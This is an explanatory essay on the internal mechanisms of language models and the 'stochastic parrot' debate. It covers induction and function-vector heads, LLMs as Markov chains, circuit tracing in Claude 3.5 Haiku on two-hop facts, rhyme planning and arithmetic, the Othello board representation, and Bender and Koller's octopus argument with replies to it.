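A model can pick up something new during a conversation even though its weights are fixed. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave models prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers, followed by a fifth pair with the label missing. One such prompt might be 3 and 5 (A), 1 and 2 (B), 4 and 5 (A), 2 and 3 (B), then 6 and 3. The hidden rule is that a pair gets an A if its sum is more than 7, so the answer is A. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model has to work out the task from examples in its context.

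The best-known account of how this happens comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern: if token A came before token B earlier in the context and A now appears again, the head raises the score of B. Suppose the user has mentioned a letting agent with the invented name Zelmar Quist, and each name is one token. It takes two heads in different layers to complete the name the next time:

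1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "Quist" now also indicates that "Zelmar" came before.
2. When "Zelmar" appears again, the induction head's query matches the key at "Quist", because of the copied information.
3. The induction head gives that position a high attention weight and raises the score of "Quist" as the next token.

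The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and no count of phrases in the training text could predict how such a sequence continues. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) likewise states that corpus statistics "cannot supply" the links these heads form between tokens. So a language model can learn from a corpus how to handle combinations that the corpus doesn't contain.

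Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, were responsible for most in-context learning. They followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed just as the models suddenly got better at using their context. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

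These heads form during training; nobody programs them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines how they form in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Training could move the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and 3 of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

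Later work attributes a smaller role to induction heads in learning tasks from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared them with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task itself. If researchers extract the vector for a task such as producing antonyms and insert it while a model processes a prompt with no antonym examples, the model will produce antonyms. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on prompts with ten examples each. Removing function vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, as long as the researchers kept the heads that scored highly as both types.

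The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Many function vector heads were also induction heads earlier in training, so the simpler mechanism may help the other develop.

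But *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) had found large effects in Llama-3-8B. Blocking the pattern-matching in 1% of the induction heads did about as much damage as removing those heads entirely. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the effects attributed to induction heads in studies like this one came from heads that do both jobs. That is plausible, but the largest model they tested was slightly smaller than Llama-3-8B, so the question isn't fully settled for large models.

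In Wang's number task, some of the heads that responded to the example labels made the wrong answer more likely in three Pythia models (small open models made for research). Switching these heads off raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, in one case from 54.6% to 61.4%. Some of the same heads supported the right answer in a different task. With two possible labels, 54.6% is barely better than guessing, so these models had hardly learned the rule. The four examples above also fit another rule, though, "A if the second number is more than 3", which gives B for the last pair.

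### The Markov-chain description

People who want to deflate language models sometimes call them Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, and the oldest language models were chains of a very simple kind. A table of word pairs estimates the next word by counting:

$$p(\text{damp} \mid \text{was}) = \frac{\text{number of times "was damp" appears}}{\text{number of times "was" appears}}$$

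If "was" appears 1,000 times in the corpus and "was damp" twice, the probability of "damp" after "was" is 0.002, whether the sentence is about a bedroom wall or a bus. Longer tables, known as n-gram models, count sequences of $n$ words and help only a little. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A model that counts three-word sequences uses only "city in" to predict the next word, so "London" doesn't affect which country it predicts. In practice $n$ can't go much beyond 4 or 5, because most longer sequences never appear in any corpus. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a vocabulary of 100,000 words needs $10^{5n}$ table entries, and that a combination missing from the training text gets a probability of zero. If "Zelmar Quist" were missing, the model would never predict "Quist" after "Zelmar",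 however often the user had mentioned the agent.

A large language model with a fixed maximum context is a Markov chain. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* by treating the whole context as the state. Each step draws a token, adds it to the context and, once the context is full, deletes the oldest token. The new context depends only on the previous context and the token drawn, which is all that the definition of a Markov chain requires.

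The number of states is enormous, however. The word-pair table has one state per word, so 50,000 words give 50,000 states. With 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, a language model has

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

states of full length, and the shorter contexts hardly add to the total. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about $10^{9{,}632}$, compared with $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens of training text. Training can't have supplied a count for more than a vanishing share of them. The network has to compute the probabilities for nearly every context it receives, and "Markov chain" doesn't specify how.

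Zekri and colleagues used this description to study the long-run behaviour of a tiny model, trained on a sequence of zeros and ones with a context of at most three digits. The model has only 14 states (2 + 4 + 8), so they could write out the full table. At temperature 1, it took about 300 steps for the starting point to stop mattering, and at temperature 2 only 30. But an ordinary chat ends long before its starting point stops mattering. Until the context is full, each token makes it longer, so the chain never visits the same state twice. And once a product adds search results, the context alone no longer determines the probabilities for what comes next, because the results depend on the outside world.

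The Markov label sounds damning because of the word-pair table, where the whole process is looking up a count. In noughts and crosses, the next move can depend only on the current board. One program might look up its moves in a stored table while another works through every possible continuation, and both fit the Markov description equally well. The proof by Zekri and colleagues covers any model of this form that ends in a softmax, whatever happens inside the network.

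## What the model computes before it writes a word

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, using a loss that depends only on the model's output probabilities. Training therefore favours any computation that lowers the loss, whether the network retrieves a stored answer or works one out. Critics often infer from this training objective that the finished model does only surface prediction, but the objective does not specify how the network produces its predictions.

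Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, note that a trained model is distinct from its training process and need not share the nature of the training objective. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, imagines breeding chimpanzees for a trillion years, where only the 1% best at guessing the next word of human texts reproduce. The early winners might just guess "the" a lot. Later ones might complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and eventually general reasoning skills might help too. Grunewald admits that this is very speculative.

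There is also a real case in which a single network seems to have gone from memorizing to calculating. Grunewald describes a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a tiny transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the total starts again at 0 when it reaches 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). The network soon got nearly all its training sums right but still failed on new ones, as if it had memorized the answers. Much later in training, its error on new sums suddenly dropped to almost nothing. When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it was treating numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles with trigonometric identities, such as:

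$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $\omega$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, so adding 113 brings the angle back to where it started. The task was the same throughout, so we can't tell from the task alone which method the network used at a given time. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary addition. When the sum is a single token, several strategies work, and how the network represents numbers depends on the optimizer, the variant of gradient descent that the researchers use.

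But all this shows only that a next-token predictor could have learned to reason. Shallow shortcuts also lower the loss and are often easier to learn. Pretraining may also weaken the pressure to look ahead. If the model fails to anticipate "accountant" and predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still starts from the correct "an". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that models may learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their loss. To find out what a particular model learned, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

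### Tracing a computation

The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied one of the company's smaller commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

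For each prompt, they then did the following:

1. They swapped the neurons for features, kept the original model's attention patterns, and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the output. This gave them a graph of the computation, which they simplified by removing weak contributions and grouping similar features by hand.
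3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or boosted a group of features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

The third step is essential because the graph describes the imitation and may be wrong about the model. The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts cover a small fraction of what the model computed. The cases they published are the successes, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

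### Dallas, Texas, Austin

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have first found the state and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, since the two names often appear together.

The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was more direct. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

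Next, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found using the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. The model must have used some representation of the state to select the capital, because an association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer.

Models may not generally answer two-step questions this way. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it has often seen that name alongside Johansson's, or because it's a good guess for many questions. The researchers therefore left out questions where the name in the question and the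 answer might have appeared together in training.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out memorized answers by training models on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one but failed to combine two invented facts, which shows that knowing two facts doesn't guarantee being able to combine them. According to earlier work reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the intermediate fact correctly but don't use it in later layers.

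Size and training also matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on simple two-step questions about which people were born in the same year. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

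Commercial models have since become much better at this. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. There is a small chance that Gemini was reasoning in hidden text.

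These scores came from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The numbers give no information about the answer, but adding them raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-step questions from 17% to 31%. Presumably the network used the extra positions for further computation, whose results it could pass on through the cached keys and values.

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on longer chains. To answer one question, the model had to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly all 20 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, and to 20% when it also described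 the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace.

This was an informal test of 24 prompts, and nobody looked inside the model, so the model may have skipped some of the steps. But Subramani made up many of the questions, which makes memorized answers unlikely. Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects this gives it more chances to retrieve facts.

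### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing any sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit", and the words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. So the model had used the word that would end the line to choose earlier ones.

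The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote about "the peaceful night". When they added a "green" feature at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They added "green" and "rabbit" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

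This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a word several tokens in advance. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

### Do other models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and to write earlier text that prepares for it. A model that only remembers which sound it has to rhyme with would meet at most the first condition.

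Researchers found very short-range planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The version with 14 billion weights usually got this right, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Boosting these features in medium-sized models that got it wrong made "an" more likely, so those models already had part of the mechanism.

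The result was weaker for couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models mostly started the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They also changed the rhyme by altering activations at the end of the first line. In one case, Gemma2 9B's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model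 fill in that word. Even without the first line, the model produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

I think both results fit a model that prepares for the rhyme only over the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for "night" that were active just before the model wrote "in the night", and a phrase like that would raise the score in the test Maar and colleagues used. In the model they examined most closely, the attention heads that carried information about the rhyme also mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

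Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the line break using probes, small classifiers that read information out of a model's activations. In the largest models of three families, the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of second lines switched to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the rhyming word itself. So information can be present at a position without the model using it there. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to read a model's choice to use a tool before it wrote any reasoning, and for the same reason they backed up the results with interventions.

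Small models show even less sign of planning at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. A word inserted at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. When Jacopin copied all the activations at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin thinks these results limit where the Claude result applies but do not refute it.

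The same model can plan in one task and improvise in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. But when the model wrote a program for the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, a feature for the 2 in the last bracket was already influencing the first bracket. Suppressing that feature made the model switch to a different method, which failed the tests.

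### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The reply about the flats contained a subtraction, and the evidence that models use shortcuts is strongest for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons implement narrow rules, such as promoting answers in a particular range or with a particular pattern of digits. Together, many such rules can make the right answer the most likely one, even though no single neuron calculates it.

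Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. Another set responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. Together they favour 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. (Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1.)

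This method differs from the one taught in schools, but it requires far less memorization than storing every sum. A table of 100 digit pairs is enough to give the last digit of the sum for all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in very different texts. In one, the model was predicting the year of a journal citation from the volume number, 36, and the journal's founding year, which ended in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

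Other researchers have found more orderly mechanisms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that compute the sum of two numbers using periodic functions, much like the angles in the modular addition network. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews further accounts, including separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also cites an explanation that models adding very long numbers tend to get a digit wrong by one because noise pushes an internal signal for the carry over a boundary. Looking up whole sums would not explain that error.

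The €170 in the reply about the flats could therefore come from a collection of narrow rules, something between looking up an answer and carrying out a subtraction. Whether these rules count as an algorithm matters less than which sums they get right. They can give correct answers to sums that were not in the training data, but they can also fail where they don't combine correctly.

### A model of the board

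Critics also doubt that language models represent the things their text is about. Grunewald quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argues that larger models have better statistics about word sequences but still lack "cognitive models of the world". Board games are a convenient test of this because researchers know the exact state of the board after each move.

In a 2022 experiment that Grunewald describes, Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on records of Othello games. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. When they altered this representation mid-game, the network's predictions for the next move changed to match the altered board. As with Texas and California, the intervention shows that the network was using the representation.

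However, the experiment doesn't show how the network computes the board position. It might apply the rules of Othello to each move in turn, or it might combine many narrow rules that each identify the contents of a square after certain sequences of moves. Someone who thinks a model of the board must work for any legal game could accept the experiment and still deny that the network has one. Unusual positions would be the best test, since narrow rules are more likely to fail there.

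Othello also has 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is much easier to model than renting a flat. Grunewald concedes that no model could represent the real world as completely as it could represent a game, but points out that people manage with rough models of each other too.

### What carries over from one task to another

The interventions on Texas, "rabbit" and the Othello board show that a next-token predictor can compute intermediate results and use them. They don't show that it applies a general reasoning ability to every task. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks where it lowers the loss most. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried a rhyme contributed little when the same model answered questions.

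Nobody has traced how a model produces a recommendation like the one for Park Road. To do so convincingly, researchers would have to find the model's representations of the damp, the rents and the bus ride, and show that changing them changes which flat it recommends.

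## The stochastic parrots argument and the replies to it

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper, but most of the argument behind it comes from a 2020 paper. That argument is more about meaning than reasoning. Someone could accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku computed with a representation of Texas and still deny that the model knows what "Texas" means.

### The octopus

*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the controversy, traces it to a blog post, a response and a long Twitter argument in 2018. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, then set out the case that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

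They call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, a form. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of intents. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, and intents are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants someone to open.

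Bender and Koller also recognize that an expression has a conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it. "There is damp in the bedroom" has one conventional meaning, but a surveyor may say it to warn a buyer, and a tenant to get the landlord to pay for repairs. The listener starts from the conventional meaning and uses knowledge of the speaker and the situation to work out the intent. Bender and Koller claim that form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn either kind of meaning.

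In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think O must fail here, because the task requires connecting words with real things. They tried the bear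 question on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller make the same point with two smaller thought experiments. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub without seeing what any program outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photos, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous and unfair, and use them to show that the training data doesn't link code to its output or words to images. Children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when the speaker was in the room but not when the speaker was on a screen.

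### A prediction and a definition

The prediction in the octopus story that O will eventually give itself away has held up poorly. According to an appendix to the paper, completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. Yet Yue and colleagues found that base models can solve many competition problems given enough attempts, and a current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears.

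Bender and Koller considered whether a huge amount of text might be enough, and answered that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O could also compute new replies from regularities in the old ones, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku computes sums without storing each one. Bender and Koller also say that the amount of text makes no difference, so a defender can't object that O heard only two people while language models have read a large part of the internet.

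The story also depends on a definition of understanding that good performance can't refute. If understanding requires a link to something outside language, even a perfect reply doesn't prove that the link exists. Bender and Koller discuss models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They grant that great success by such models would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but if we extend it to advice, programming and mathematics, we learn very little about what a model can do from the claim that it doesn't understand.

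### The paper that coined the phrase

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), is mainly about whether language models can be too big. The largest model it lists for 2019 has 8.3 billion weights, and the largest for 2021 has 1.57 trillion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses environmental harm. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and points out that the people most exposed to climate change are often the least likely to benefit from the models. It then criticizes the training text, which overrepresents young people and rich countries, contains a lot of prejudice, and is too large for anyone to document afterwards. It recommends that developers weigh the costs first, select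 and document their data carefully, and look for research directions other than making models larger.

The parrot comparison appears only in the sixth section of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They say it generates text with no intent to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

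"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that the coherence of a language model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". The text seems meaningful because of how people read. They build a rough picture of the writer, including what the writer believes and wants and what writer and reader both know, and use it to interpret the words. They do this even when they don't know who the writer is, and they can't easily stop when there is no writer.

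Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The output was fluent, so readers who couldn't check the Arabic assumed it was what he had meant.

### The argument in six lines

Put together, the two papers argue roughly as follows:

1. Meaning connects linguistic form with something outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting form.
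3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the connection.
4. So a language model doesn't learn meaning.
5. Readers imagine a mind behind fluent text, whether or not there is one.
6. So a reader's impression that the text is meaningful is no evidence that the model understands it.

Lines 5 and 6 don't depend on the first four, and good evidence supports them. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. If people could imagine a mind behind ELIZA, they could imagine one behind almost anything that writes. But people also imagine a mind behind a letter from their mother, and they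 are right to, so the habit doesn't show that there is no mind behind the text.

None of the six lines mentions reasoning. To conclude that language models don't reason, a critic needs to add that reasoning requires meaning. Bender and Koller believe something close to this, writing that the reasoning behind a meaningful response must connect what the input means with information about the world.

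That seems too strong as a general rule. Anyone can work out that if all daxes are wugs and Pip is a dax, then Pip is a wug, without knowing what a dax is. They do need to know how "all" and "if" work, but usage in text reveals a lot about that. A system can also subtract 980 from 1,150 correctly without knowing what a euro buys. But experience of the world might make a difference in judging whether avoiding damp is worth €170 a month.

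### Can text teach what words refer to?

Researchers call the link between words and the world "grounding". Suppose the islanders' "coconut" had always referred to some other fruit that was just as hard, round and easy to throw. The messages could have been exactly the same, so line 3 is right to the extent that O could never learn which fruit it was by listening.

But O could still learn from the messages that a coconut is hard, that it grows on trees and that a catapult can throw it. Text carries a lot of information about how things are related, even if it doesn't establish what those things are, and much practical advice depends mainly on the relations. The Othello network, for example, built its representation of the board from lists of moves alone.

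Bender and Koller anticipated this sort of reply. They grant that models pick up "some reflection of meaning", which is much more cautious than the 2021 paper's "without any reference to meaning". They argue that the numbers inside a network don't count as meaning because nothing connects them with the world. In the Othello case, it was indeed the researchers who matched activations with squares. Their argument defends the claim about meaning, but not the 2021 paper's claim that no model of the world lies behind the text, because the Othello network used its board representation without anyone's help.

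In *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence defence of the 2021 passage, Salvaggio (2026) answers that a language model may have a model of its own closed world, but that this world consists of how people talk. A chatbot with access to a live timetable is more useful, but Salvaggio thinks little changes at the level of meaning, because the model still receives the state of the train as text. Bender has said more bluntly that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache".

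A traveller who looks at a departure board also learns about the train from text, which is a problem for the timetable argument. If the traveller understands the board and the chatbot doesn't, the reason must be something else, such as that the traveller has been on trains before or wants to catch this one.

The other main reply is that line 2 is out of date, because people coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for models trained only to predict text, and today's systems are nothing like them. Developers now also train many models on images and with rewards for correct results. In their paper, Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a system could learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data represents what people intend.

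Bender and Koller's Java example shows how much they concede. They define the meaning of a program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner that could recognize and interpret such tests might learn what Java means. When developers run a model's code against tests and reward the model for passing, they supply that kind of information directly. Photos paired with descriptions do the same in the example of the jumping dogs.

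So the argument that models can't learn meaning even in principle no longer applies to the systems most people use. Those systems may still not have learned meaning, because a model may find a shortcut in the new data too.

Salvaggio concedes that human feedback connects a model with people outside it, and finds it hardest to accept the passage's claim that the text reflects no model of the reader. Bender still writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "only manipulating linguistic form", and treats human feedback as hidden, badly paid labour rather than as a source of meaning.

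Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026) relies less on what the training data lacks than on what communication involves. In its example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining, and B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." B's "yes" has a clear conventional meaning, but A and B still have to work out together what B committed to. On this view, communication is something people do together, and machines aren't designed to take part. Adding pictures and rewards to the training wouldn't change that, although a chatbot can at least imitate correcting such a misunderstanding.

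In the lecture, Bender also responds to the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who in 2021 likened language models to Deafblind people. He cited the writings of the Deafblind author Helen Keller to argue that people don't need any one particular sense to form concepts. Bender objects that he can't show that the models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison demeans disabled people by likening them to something that isn't human. The first objection is sound, and Keller also had touch and a teacher, while a model trained only on text has neither. But Agüera y Arcas's narrower point about the senses still holds, and it counts against the view that a system must see coconuts to have the concept.

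### Seven other claims

People who call a chatbot a stochastic parrot often mean something other than the claim about meaning. At least seven other claims go by the same name, and different evidence would count against each:

| Claim | What would count against it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple statistics:** the output follows from counts of which words follow which | Internal states that affect the output and aren't word counts | Reasoning |
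| **No reasoning process:** the answers may be right, but nothing inside the model reasons | Finding the required operation at work inside the model | Reasoning |
| **Artefact of optimization:** training produced surface patterns that fail when the problems change | Success on problems unlike the training data | Reasoning |
| **Fixed knowledge:** the model can't revise its beliefs, because its weights don't change | Answers that change appropriately with new evidence | Reasoning, in part |
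| **No accountability:** nobody answers for what the text asserts | Somebody having to answer for it | Responsibility |
| **No goals:** the model isn't trying to achieve anything | Pursuing an end in new ways when the first attempts fail | Deciding |
| **A missing ingredient:** the model lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | Nothing that a model could do | Neither, unless reasoning requires that ingredient |

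The first claim is false of large language models, which compute probabilities for contexts that no table of counts could cover. Bender and colleagues never quite made that claim, and they contrast transformers with older models that used about five words of context. But "haphazardly stitching together" sequences that a model has "observed" sounds like a description of those older models, so many readers understandably thought they had made it.

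Whether the second claim is true depends on which process the critic means by reasoning. If reasoning means working out an intermediate result and then using it, the experiment with Dallas and Texas found an example. A critic who rejects every operation as soon as researchers find it is instead making the last claim in the table. Bender's version is more careful. Bender suggests in the encyclopedia article that the system may be modeling the distribution of words, which the people testing it mistake for reasoning. Bender adds that good test scores don't establish an ability unless someone can explain how the system produces the right answers.

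That's a reasonable demand, and so far researchers have met it for only a few prompts. But Bender's alternative again assumes that a system that produces likely text can't also be reasoning. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, which introduces a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, makes the same assumption. It asks whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. Bubeck could accept that a chatbot consists of data and calculations and still say it understands.

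The third claim had strong support when the two papers appeared. Google's BERT model had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Researchers then added examples that negated one part of the originals, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's performance fell to chance. Newer models need the same kind of test, because the training objective alone can't settle the matter and high scores alone wouldn't distinguish them from BERT.

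A chatbot with fixed knowledge can still change its recommendation when the user reports that the landlord will fix the damp. GPT-3 could learn from examples in its context before the 2021 paper appeared. A critic may say that this only simulates a change of belief, because the change disappears when the conversation ends. But people with severe amnesia also lose new information, and they can still follow an argument while it lasts. The lack of lasting memory limits a chatbot's ability to learn from its mistakes, but it doesn't show that the chatbot can't reason within a conversation.

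Accountability has a better claim to be what the 2021 paper was about. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues discuss language models inside larger systems that steer their style or topic. They propose to distinguish such steering from real communicative intent by asking whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", has accountability for the truth of what it says. The words in brackets have an odd consequence. If a court made a company liable for its chatbot's false statements, the system could pass the test without a single change to its weights. In the other direction, someone who publishes a proof anonymously may never answer for it, and has certainly reasoned. So this test tells us who is responsible for a text, and very little about how the text came about. (Some philosophers do hold that reasoning just is giving reasons that one can answer for, which would connect the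 two again.)

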